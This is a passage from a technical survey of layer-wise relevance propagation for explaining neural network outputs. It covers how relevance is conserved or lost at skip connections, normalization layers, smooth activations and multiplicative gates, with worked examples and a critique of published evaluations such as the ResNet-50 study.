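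They compared the method with AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers that assigns no relevance to position. On three Llama models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the new method scored better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The position part alone scored close to AttnLRP and sometimes better. On DeiT, which uses learned position vectors, they removed image patches in order of relevance. When they removed the least relevant patches first, accuracy for the predicted class stayed an average of 3.97 points higher with the new method than with AttnLRP. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the new method was worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

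Accounting for the missing relevance may not have produced these gains. A token's final score adds only the positive parts of its content and position relevance, so the finished map does not sum to the output even if the underlying rules conserve relevance. This way of summing has a large effect. On the film reviews, the main score of the largest model was 0.779 with AttnLRP and 0.796 with the full method (higher is better). When Bakish and colleagues switched off the layer-by-layer collection of positive position relevance, the full method's score fell to 0.759.

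## Skip connections

The sum of a token embedding and a position vector is one of many additions inside a modern network. Most of the others come from skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output:

$$y = x + F(x) .$$

Here $F$ stands for the layers inside the block, called the branch. Convolutional networks of the ResNet family consist mostly of such blocks, and transformers use skip connections around their attention and feed-forward layers. The relevance of $y$ must be propagated along two paths, but most descriptions of LRP cover only two consecutive layers. Conservation does not require an extension of LRP for these networks, although some researchers have concluded that LRP needs one.

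### Addition conserves relevance

An addition is a weighted sum with no bias in which every weight is 1. If a unit adds a skip value $s$ and a branch value $m$ and holds relevance $R$, LRP-0 gives

$$R_s = \frac{s}{s+m}\, R , \qquad R_m = \frac{m}{s+m}\, R .$$

The fractions add up to one, so the addition conserves relevance whenever $s + m$ is not zero. The block's input receives $R_s$ directly, plus whatever the branch passes down from $R_m$. Biases inside the branch still absorb their share of the relevance, but the skip connection loses none. The same holds for the direct input term in state-space layers.

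For example, adding a skip connection from $x_1$ to the output of the small network gives $y = 2h_1 - h_2 + x_1$, which is 7 at the point (2, 1). LRP-0 assigns 6, −1 and 2 to the three terms. The hidden units pass 2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, as they did without the skip connection, and the skip connection adds another 2 to $x_1$. The input scores are 4 and 3, which sum to the output, 7.

Gradient×Input also conserves relevance here, because doubling both terms of an addition doubles the result. *HiLRP* (2026), an LRP method for vision transformers, uses this by leaving the additions to automatic differentiation, while it has explicit rules for attention, normalization, activation functions and linear layers.

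Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove the general case, where connections may skip any number of layers but never form a loop. If every hidden unit passes down as much relevance as it receives, the relevance of the inputs sums to the output score. They also show that relevance is conserved when each unit's relevance is divided in proportion to any numbers assigned to its incoming connections, as long as those numbers don't sum to zero at a unit that has to pass relevance on. LRP-0 uses the contributions themselves, but using their absolute values or setting every number to one would also conserve relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri note that many choices satisfy their theorem, and that satisfying it does not guarantee a faithful result.

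The two-parameter rule of Bach and colleagues, often used with α = 2 for positive contributions and β = −1 for negative ones, can fail to conserve relevance at an addition. If a unit adds a skip value of 3 and a branch value of 1, there are no negative contributions, so implementations drop the β term and a relevance of 4 becomes 8. In a ResNet, the value on an unmodified skip connection comes out of a ReLU and is never negative, so this happens wherever the branch value is positive. Gibaru and Nyiri restore conservation by giving all the relevance to the contributions present when they have the same sign.

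The z+ rule can also fail to conserve relevance. If it selects contributions by their sign, it cannot assign relevance to either of the two terms added at a skip connection when both are negative. Gibaru and Nyiri report that the rule lost part of the output's relevance on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with skip connections and both positive and negative hidden values.

### Cancellation

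The main difficulty with skip connections is that the skip value and the branch value can nearly cancel. Suppose the skip value is 3 and the branch value is −2.5, so the unit's value is 0.5, and its relevance is also 0.5. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 3 to the skip connection and −2.5 to the branch. These sum to 0.5, so relevance is conserved, but their absolute values sum to 5.5, eleven times the unit's relevance.

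In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) give a more extreme example. A unit adds $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$, which sum to 1 for any $a$. If the unit's relevance is 1 and $a = 10$, the two terms receive relevances of about 22,026 and −22,025. Chefer et al. encountered this kind of instability when they applied LRP to the skip connections of transformers.

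The effect can grow from block to block. Consider a block with two units in which each branch subtracts five sixths of the other unit:

$$u' = u - \tfrac{5}{6} v , \qquad v' = v - \tfrac{5}{6} u .$$

If both units start at 3, the first block reduces them to 0.5, and each further block divides them by six again. Let the output be the first unit after the last block, with relevance $r$. In the backward pass, LRP-0 multiplies relevance by 6 on each skip connection and by −5 in each branch.

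| Blocks passed | First unit | Second unit | Total | Total of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $r$ | 0 | $r$ | $r$ |
| 1 | $6r$ | $-5r$ | $r$ | $11r$ |
| 2 | $61r$ | $-60r$ | $r$ | $121r$ |
| 3 | $666r$ | $-665r$ | $r$ | $1{,}331r$ |

Every row would pass a check of the sum, and in this network the scores are correct. The output is a small difference between two large quantities, and because the blocks are linear, setting the first unit to zero before three blocks lowers the output by exactly $666r$.

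In a ReLU network, large opposing scores are less useful because they describe a slope that may change with a small change in the input. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so LRP-0 can be unstable without them. Skip connections add another place in every block where large values can cancel.

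The usual remedies for cancellation work poorly at an addition. LRP-γ favours positive weights, but both weights are 1, so it returns 3 and −2.5 for every γ. The z+ rule has the same problem if it selects by the sign of the weight, as in the formula given earlier. LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 reduces the messages only to 2.5 and −2.08 and absorbs 17% of the relevance. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) points out that a method must account for this loss explicitly to conserve relevance exactly.

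### Splits that keep the scores small

The simplest repair gives half the relevance to each path. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, call an even split common practice and use it on a ResNet18. Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, use it in a system that predicts a bearing's remaining life from vibrations. They call the rule LRP-0, but LRP-0 would divide the relevance in proportion to the two paths' values. They also write that stored activations determine how much relevance goes through the skip connection, but their formula divides the relevance by the number of inputs and contains no activations.

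Another fix divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) proposed this split, called ratio-based splitting, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*.

Chefer and colleagues keep the proportional rule and rescale its result. Let $S$ be the total relevance arriving at the addition, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the proportional rule sends to the two terms $u$ and $v$, each summed over all their entries. Every entry of $u$ then becomes

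$$\bar{R}^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u} ,$$

and likewise for $v$.

Their first lemma shows that the proportional rule conserves relevance at an addition but not, in general, at a matrix product, which has degree 2. Their second lemma shows that the rescaled scores conserve relevance in both cases and that each term's total lies between 0 and $S$. At a product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so the rescaling halves each factor's relevance, which is equivalent to the half rule.

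The table compares the rules for a skip value of 3, a branch value of −2.5 and a relevance of 0.5.

| Rule | Skip connection | Branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.08 | 0.42 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Split by absolute value | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.5 |
| Rescaling of Chefer and colleagues | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.5 |

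The last three rules keep the scores small by giving the branch positive relevance, even though the branch lowered the unit's value from 3 to 0.5. In the chain of two-unit blocks, the equal split assigns $r/2$ to each unit after one block, and the split by absolute value comes within 0.1% of that after three blocks. But setting the second unit to zero would raise the output by $665r$. These rules prevent the explosion but also remove the information that the two units have opposing effects on the output.

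The equal split can also move the amplification into the branch. Suppose the skip value is 3, the branch value is 0.01 and the relevance is 3.01. The equal split sends 1.505 into a branch that contributed almost nothing. If the branch's last layer computed its value as 1 − 0.99, LRP-0 turns this relevance into 150.5 and −149. The split by absolute value sends only 0.01 into the branch, which LRP-0 divides into 1 and −0.99. An equal split is therefore safer with a rule such as z+, which does not amplify relevance.

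The rescaling of Chefer and colleagues gives the same result as the split by absolute value for a single unit, but not for a whole layer, because it multiplies all entries of a term by one common factor. If $S_u$ and $S_v$ have the same sign, that factor is 1 and the scores don't change, however large they are. If they have opposite signs, the rescaling reverses every sign in one of the terms. For example, suppose the skip connection receives 3 in total and the branch receives −4 and 1.5 at two positions. The rescaling turns the branch scores into 0.36 and −0.14, so a position that supported the output now appears to oppose it. The second lemma is correct, but it limits only the totals and not the scores at individual positions.

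Chefer and colleagues start from a relevance of 1 instead of the output score. In each attention layer, they multiply relevance by gradients, keep the positive part and add the identity matrix to represent the skip connection. Their final explanation is the product of these matrices rather than the rescaled relevance, and it no longer divides the output among the inputs.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, also choose one ratio per layer. They multiply activations by gradients, sum the absolute values for the attention path and for the skip path, and divide the relevance in proportion to the two sums. If there is only one unit and the branch value replaces the attention path's output, this is again the split by absolute value. Their relevance starts as a map of absolute values that sums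 to 1, so it ranks parts of an image but does not show which parts lowered the score.

### LRP on ResNet-50

The most detailed test of these splits, by Otsuki and colleagues, uses ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks. In most blocks, the skip connection is an identity shortcut, which passes its input on unchanged. In the others, the branch changes the size of the data, so the skip connection applies a linear projection to match.

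The method applies the z+ rule to convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers. It passes relevance unchanged through ReLUs and batch normalization, even though batch normalization rescales and shifts each channel. At each addition, it splits relevance between the inputs according to their absolute values. Finally, it rounds the finished map to eight levels, a step called heat quantization.

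The tests used 1,000 images each from ImageNet and a dataset of bird photographs. The main score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, here in percent. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuki and colleagues | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
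| LRP baseline | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 |

On the bird photographs, their method averaged 58.2, compared with 45.7 for Score-CAM, the best competitor, and 1.1 for the LRP baseline. However, on ImageNet, 31.1% of its maps scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average. In the 100 worst cases, the highlighted area was too small in 40, too large in 25 and in the wrong place in 35.

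### Projection shortcuts

Otsuki and colleagues accept that the original LRP can handle identity shortcuts but write that it cannot be applied directly when the skip connection changes the size of the data. This is hard to defend, because a projection shortcut is a 1×1 convolution, which is a linear layer, and LRP already has rules for linear layers. Suppose a projection computes $2x_1 - x_2$ at the point (2, 1), so the skip value is 3. Adding the earlier branch value of −2.5 gives an output of 0.5. LRP-0 sends relevance 3 to the projection, which passes 4 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. With the −2.5 in the branch, the total relevance is still 0.5. Otsuki and colleagues also send relevance through the projection as they would through any other linear layer.

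Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also treat the projection as an ordinary convolution. Their rule avoids small denominators by dividing by the number of incoming connections instead of the weighted sum, so it conserves relevance only up to a factor. That factor can differ between the branch and the skip connection, and adding the relevance from the two produced visible artefacts on ResNet-50. They therefore rescale each path so that its total relevance is the same at the bottom of the block as at the top, but they acknowledge that this brings back the risk of dividing by a small number. LRP-0 doesn't need rescaling, because both paths already conserve relevance.

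A projection shortcut that uses a 1×1 filter with a stride of two reads only one pixel in four, so when relevance is upsampled along that path, it all lands on a regular grid. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute most of the artefacts in another published ResNet map to this upsampling. It may also explain the grid patterns that Otsuki and colleagues saw with the split by absolute value and left for future study.

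### Why the sums come out exact

Otsuki and colleagues tested conservation on 100 ImageNet images by adding up the relevance at the inputs to the network, the first block and the last block. The sum matched the predicted probability of the class at all three places. This is surprising at first, because ResNet-50 contains constants that should absorb relevance.

The sums match because their rules assign no relevance to the constants. Their z+ rule omits the bias, and their batch normalization rule passes on all the relevance it receives, even though the layer adds a constant to each channel. This amounts to dropping the bias from the denominator.

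Passing relevance unchanged through batch normalization can also assign it to the wrong inputs. Suppose a convolution adds contributions of 3 and −1 from two non-negative inputs, and batch normalization multiplies the result by −1 and adds 3. The final value is 1, and the input with the negative weight has raised it. The z+ rule uses only the convolution's weights, so it gives all the relevance to the other input, which lowered the value. Zimmermann and Loho merge normalization layers into the neighbouring linear or convolutional layers before applying LRP, so that it uses weights with their effective signs.

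Every rule in the method divides relevance into shares that add up to one, so the sums would match for any starting number, even one unrelated to the network. The test confirms that the code implements the formulas correctly, but it cannot show whether the shares are reasonable.

### Where the high scores come from

Otsuki and colleagues varied how relevance is split between the shortcut and the branch. They also tried sending none through identity shortcuts, so that all the relevance in those blocks goes through the branch.

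| Relevance through identity shortcuts | Split | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Yes | Equal | 55.3 | 3.6 | 51.7 |
| No | Absolute value | 54.3 | 3.3 | 51.0 |
| Yes | Absolute value | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

The full method scores best, but only by 2.8 to 3.5 points, and the ImageNet results come from a single run. With an equal split, using the identity shortcuts adds only 0.7 points. The versions that ignore those shortcuts still score 51.0, far above the LRP baseline's 1.1. The paper presents its treatment of identity shortcuts as a central part of the method, but this treatment accounts for little of the method's advantage over that baseline.

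Heat quantization has a much larger effect. In a separate comparison, the score was 51.0 with it and 37.6 without it. This comparison apparently used a weaker rule than the final method, because its three scores with quantization are identical to those in the rows without identity shortcuts. Without quantization, that rule leads Grad-CAM by only 0.5 points. Otsuki and colleagues report no score for the final method without quantization.

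The gain from quantization is also difficult to interpret. The insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, and rounding can create ties but can't reverse the order of two pixels. The 13.4-point gain must therefore come from how the tests order tied pixels, which the attribution does not determine. The rounded map also does not generally sum to the output, so the conservation check and the headline scores apply to different maps.

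The choice of propagation rule also matters more than the split. When Otsuki and colleagues replaced the z+ rule with LRP-ε in the later blocks, their method's score rose from 54.5 to 64.4. This gain is almost three times the largest gain from splitting, though they describe it as slight. The LRP baseline scored 1.1 both with its original rule, LRP-ε throughout, and with the same mixture of rules.

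Other work suggests that such a low baseline is not typical of LRP on residual networks. Zimmermann and Loho ran LRP-γ from the Zennit library on a ResNet18 with default settings. They deleted the most relevant pixels first and measured how far the class score fell over the first 20% (higher is better). LRP-γ scored 1.737, just behind Guided Backpropagation at 1.757 and far ahead of a random ranking at 1.067 and Grad-CAM at 0.829. Grad-CAM was better at placing its highest score on the object, doing so in 94.5% of images against 85.2% for LRP-γ. Otsuki and colleagues used a different network and test, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but LRP clearly can produce useful maps for a ResNet.

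Zimmermann and Loho's own LRP variant, which uses the equal split, scored 0.697 in the same deletion test, below the random ranking. This is not clear evidence against the equal split, because the variant first rewrites the network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights, and it also scored slightly below random on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri obtained their best faithfulness score with a conserving rule that splits a unit's relevance according to how active the unit is. The rule divides the unit's value by the largest value in its layer, gives that fraction of the relevance to the positive contributions, and gives the rest to the negative ones. If the largest value in the layer is 5, the unit with value 0.5 sends 0.05 through the skip connection and 0.45 into the branch that nearly cancelled it. Splitting by absolute value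 also conserves relevance exactly, but it gives slightly more to the skip connection than to the branch.

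## Smooth activation functions and normalization layers

An addition conserves relevance because doubling its inputs doubles its output. In current transformers, this proportionality does not hold for smooth activation functions, which have largely replaced the ReLU, or for normalization layers, which rescale the vectors that pass through the network. Gradient×Input moderately distorts the total relevance for most smooth activations and loses nearly all of it at a normalization layer.

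### SiLU and GELU

The SiLU activation multiplies its input by the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$y = x\,\sigma(x) .$$

Far from zero it behaves much like a ReLU. Near zero it does not, since doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.731 to 1.762, which is more than double. The product rule gives the slope $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma'(x)$, and multiplying by the input gives

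$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = x\,\sigma(x) + \sigma'(x)\,x^2 = y + \sigma'(x)\,x^2 .$$

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation for Mamba's SiLU layers and identifies the last term as the violation of conservation. The term is positive for every nonzero $x$ and never exceeds 0.44.

The GELU, common in vision transformers, replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The same steps give an excess of $\varphi(x)\,x^2$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

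| $x$ | SiLU output | Gradient×Input | GELU output | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.858 | 3.264 | 2.996 | 3.036 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.072 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| −3 | −0.142 | 0.264 | −0.004 | 0.036 |

For positive inputs, the error is at most 28% of the SiLU's output. For negative inputs, it can reverse the sign of the relevance, because both functions fall below zero and then rise back towards it as $x$ becomes more negative. A SiLU unit passes down $1 + x(1-\sigma(x))$ times the relevance it receives. This factor is 1.27 at $x = 1$, 0.27 at $x = -1$ and −1.86 at $x = -3$.

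### The identity rule

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues restore conservation by treating $\sigma(x)$ as constant. The unit then behaves as a multiplication by a fixed number, Gradient×Input returns exactly $y$, and the unit passes down all the relevance it receives:

$$R(x) = R(y) .$$

LRP-0 replaces the slope in the chain rule with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For a SiLU, this ratio is $\sigma(z)$, so LRP-0 agrees with the identity rule. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) implement the identity rule for any activation function $g$ by multiplying the input $a$ by $g(a)/a$ and blocking the gradient through that ratio, so the same code covers the GELU.

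The rule discards the term $x\,\sigma'(x)$, which describes how a change in the input alters the fraction that the unit lets through. Suppose a SiLU receives $x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -4$, so its input is −3 and its output is −0.142.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −0.088 | 0.352 | 0.264 |
| Identity rule | 0.047 | −0.190 | −0.142 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.070 | −0.873 | −0.944 |

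Removing $x_1$ moves the input from −3 to −4, where the output is closer to zero, so $x_1$ lowered the output. Gradient×Input assigns $x_1$ the correct sign, but the identity rule does not. The reverse is true for $x_2$. Only the identity rule conserves relevance, but neither method assigns the correct sign to both inputs.

The identity rule also assumes that the activation function is zero at zero, but the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is about 0.693 there. At $x = 0.01$ its output is 0.698, which is about 70 times the input but only 0.005 more than the output at zero. The identity rule still assigns all the relevance to the input, much as LRP does when it drops a bias from the denominator.

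### Why normalization loses the total

RMSNorm, the normalization layer in many current language models, divides a vector by its root mean square:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the stabilizer in LRP-ε. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both layers usually multiply each entry by a learned scale at the end, and LayerNorm also adds a learned shift.

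Without the shift and $\epsilon$, doubling the input of either layer doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the output doesn't change. The layer is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem its Gradient×Input scores sum to zero.

The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 1.4). If the rest of the network computes $f = 2y_1 + y_2$, the output is 1.8. The gradient with respect to the input is (0.364, −0.052), and multiplying it by the input gives scores of 0.364 and −0.364, which sum to 0. Treating the denominator as a constant 5 when computing the gradient gives scores of 0.4 and 1.4, which sum to the output of 1.8.

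The two sets of scores differ by a simple amount. Writing $S$ for the total relevance that arrives at the layer's output and $R_i^{\text{const}}$ for the score with a constant denominator, Gradient×Input gives

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{const}} - \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\, S .$$

The subtracted term is the entry's effect through the denominator. In the example, the second entry accounts for 49/50 of the sum of squares, so Gradient×Input subtracts 98% of 1.8 from its score of 1.4. The subtracted amounts add up to $S$ over the whole vector, so the total attribution is zero.

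But the subtracted terms describe a real effect. Setting the second entry to zero shrinks the denominator from 5 to 0.71 and raises $f$ from 1.8 to 2.83, so the entry's leave-one-out score is −1.03. Treating the denominator as constant gives the entry a score of 1.4, because this ignores how a large entry suppresses the others. In a vector with thousands of entries of similar size, removing one barely changes the denominator, so treating it as constant is a much better approximation. The approximation may still be poor for a change that affects much of the vector at once.

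### The argument and experiments of Ali and colleagues

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat Gradient×Input as a form of LRP and check it component by component. They split LayerNorm into two steps. Subtracting the mean conserves relevance, because doubling every entry doubles every difference from the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the total relevance by one minus the mean square of the normalized entries. Since the division exists to bring that mean square close to 1, almost nothing is left:

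$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i) .$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance passes through. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse. They describe the mean as taken over the tokens of a sequence. Transformers usually normalize over the features of a single token, but the algebra is the same.

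The relevance scores at the network's input need not sum to zero, because skip connections carry relevance around the normalization layers. Suppose a normalization layer passes a total relevance of 0 back to an addition, and the addition splits it into +5 for the skip connection and −5 for the branch. If the branch begins with its own normalization layer, that layer reduces the −5 to 0, and the block's input receives +5. The final sum can therefore be far above or below the network's output.

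Their repair, the LN-rule, treats the denominator as constant but keeps the gradient through the mean. What remains is a linear map, and LRP-0 applies to it:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j) ,$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. In code, this takes one call to detach the denominator, followed by ordinary Gradient×Input.

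Ali and colleagues tested conservation on a text transformer trained on film reviews (SST-2) and on a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) from connected image patches. With plain Gradient×Input, the sum of the scores matched the output poorly, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. With the LN-rule and constant attention weights, the sums followed the output closely. They attribute the small remaining gaps to biases.

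They then compared the rules on nine datasets. The activation test is an insertion test that measures the probability of the correct class (higher is better). The pruning test removes the inputs with the smallest absolute scores first and measures the squared change in the output (lower is better). The table shows results for four of the datasets. "Both" means the LN-rule and constant attention weights together.

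| Dataset | Activation: Gradient×Input | LN-rule | Both | Pruning: Gradient×Input | LN-rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Molecules (BACE) | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 2.06 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 18.06 | 17.55 | 17.49 |

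The LN-rule alone beat Gradient×Input on all nine datasets in both tests. In the pruning test on the molecules, plain Gradient×Input did worse than a random ranking, which scored 1.95. Averaged over the nine datasets, the LN-rule alone raised the activation score by 0.049 and the two rules together raised it by 0.055, so the LN-rule accounts for most of the improvement.

These results are good evidence that the LN-rule works on the models tested, but weaker evidence that it works because it conserves relevance. According to Ali and colleagues' analysis, the version with only the LN-rule still violates conservation in its attention layers, but it achieves about nine tenths of the gain. The graph transformers also had only two layers.

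### The mean and the learned shift

Ali and colleagues leave the learned scale and shift out of their analysis. The scale is an ordinary weight and causes no loss of relevance, but the shift is a bias and absorbs part of it. If a layer adds a shift of 0.5 to the second entry in the example above, $f$ rises from 1.8 to 2.3, but the scores with a constant denominator remain 0.4 and 1.4, which is 0.5 short of the output. Without the constant denominator, the input scores still sum to zero, so the inputs and biases together account for only the 0.5 from the shift.

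Treating the mean as constant as well creates another bias. Suppose an entry is 5 and the mean is 3, so subtracting the mean leaves 2 before the layer divides. If the mean is treated as constant, the entry contributes 5 and the mean contributes −3, but only the 5 is passed back to the inputs, which therefore receive 2.5 times the relevance they should. If the gradient also passes through the mean, the −3 is distributed among the entries used to compute it, and the total is correct.

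Descriptions of the repair differ on whether to detach the mean. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts LRP as a two-player game, describes detaching LayerNorm's statistics so that the layer acts on each entry separately, which implies a constant mean. *HiLRP* detaches only the denominator in its LayerNorm rule. It also tested detaching the mean in MobileViT-v2, an image classifier with a normalization layer that averages over the whole image. Localization got worse and conservation did not improve, which fits the algebra, since subtracting the mean already conserves relevance.

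### Batch normalization

Batch normalization uses a similar formula, but its mean and variance don't come from the input at test time. They are fixed averages $\mu$ and $v$ from training. With a learned scale $g$ and shift $b$, the layer computes

$$y = g\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + b = s x + t ,$$

where $s = g/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$ and $t = b - s\mu$ are constants. Gradient×Input loses only the share of $t$, and there is no input-dependent denominator to detach.

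Because the layer multiplies its input by a fixed scale $s$ and adds a fixed shift $t$, an engineer can fold it into the preceding linear or convolutional layer. The weights $w$ become $sw$, the old bias $c$ becomes $sc + t$, and the network computes the same function with one layer fewer. LayerNorm and RMSNorm cannot be folded this way because their denominators change with the input, although their learned scale and shift can move into a linear layer that follows.

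Folding batch normalization into a convolution doesn't change the result of Gradient×Input, which depends only on the function, but it can change the results of other LRP rules. Suppose two non-negative inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a convolution without a bias, and batch normalization multiplies the result by 2 and subtracts 3. The output is 1, and its relevance is also 1.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant | Sum of input scores |
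|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, folded or unfolded | 6 | −2 | −3 | 4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1, folded | 1.71 | −0.29 | −0.43 | 1.43 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1, unfolded | 1.92 | −0.32 | −0.60 | 1.60 |
| Relevance unchanged through normalization, then LRP-0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | none | 1 |

LRP-γ increases the positive weights once in the folded network and twice in the unfolded one, so the scores differ even though both networks compute the same function. Anyone comparing LRP scores between two implementations of a convolutional network therefore needs to state whether the normalization layers were folded. Assigning the constant's share to the inputs restores the sum, as in the last row.

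### Current use

The identity rule and the constant denominator are now common in LRP for large networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use them for the SiLU and RMSNorm layers of Mamba, and *HiLRP* uses them for GELU and LayerNorm. *HiLRP* also applies the constant denominator to cosine similarity, which CLIP uses to compare an image with a caption. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so it has the same degree-0 problem as a normalization layer.

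Ernst and colleagues apply both rules to three language models, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. They use the resulting gradient to choose which neurons to change, rather than to explain an output. For each neuron, they estimate how much changing it would raise the score of the correct next word. On an English-to-French task in Llama 3.2, they sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest estimated effects, and changing some of them lowered the score of the correct word. They attribute such errors to nonlinear effects that a single gradient cannot capture, and their method recomputes the estimates as it adjusts the neurons.

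## Multiplicative gates in LSTMs and gated feed-forward layers

The SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. A gate similarly multiplies a signal by a second value, but that value is computed with its own weights. Recurrent networks use gates to control what they store, and current language models use them in their feed-forward layers. Gradient×Input counts the relevance of such a product twice. Several rules remove the double counting and conserve relevance, but they differ in how much relevance they assign to the gate.

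### Why a product doubles relevance

A product of two signals has degree 2, so its Gradient×Input scores sum to twice its value. If a signal of 2 meets a gate of 3, for example, each of them gets the full 6. In general, Gradient×Input multiplies the relevance on a path through $m$ gates by $2^m$. Skip connections make this hard to correct afterwards, because different paths pass through different numbers of gates. For example, take two blocks that each add half the square of their input:

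$$h = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x \cdot x , \qquad y = h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h \cdot h .$$

At $x = 2$, $h$ is 4 and $y$ is 12. There are four paths from $y$ back to $x$.

| Path | Products on the path | Conserving share | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skip connections | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Product in the first block only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Product in the second block only | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Both products | 2 | 4 | 16 |
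| Total | | 12 | 30 |

The total is 2.5 times the output here but would be 1.9 times at $x = 1$, so dividing the scores by a constant cannot correct them. In a model with 32 gated layers, the relevance on a path through all of them would grow by a factor of more than four billion.

The repairs act at each product instead. The table compares them for a signal of 2, a gate of 3 and a relevance of 6.

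| Rule | Signal | Gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Signal-take-all | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Proportional split | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6 |

The half rule divides the gradient at the product by two. Signal-take-all treats the gate as constant. The proportional split shares relevance according to the size of the two factors, as LRP-0 does at an addition, but this makes little sense for a product. Multiplying the signal by ten and dividing the gate by ten leaves the product at 6, but changes the split from 2.4 and 3.6 to 5.91 and 0.09. The half rule and signal-take-all also conserve relevance, and this rescaling doesn't change their results.

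Both rules also match Integrated Gradients, but with different baselines. If both the signal and the gate start from zero, Integrated Gradients assigns 3 to each. If the signal starts from zero while the gate keeps its value of 3, it assigns 6 to the signal and 0 to the gate. So choosing between the rules means deciding what the gate's value would have been without the input.

### The gates of an LSTM

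An LSTM keeps a memory called the cell state, $c_t$. At each step of the sequence, it computes a candidate value $u_t$ and three gates from the current input and its own previous output. It then updates the memory and produces a new output $h_t$:

$$c_t = i_t u_t + f_t c_{t-1} , \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t) .$$

The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much the LSTM passes on. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, so it lies between 0 and 1. The candidate is usually a hyperbolic tangent of its own weighted sum and can be positive or negative.

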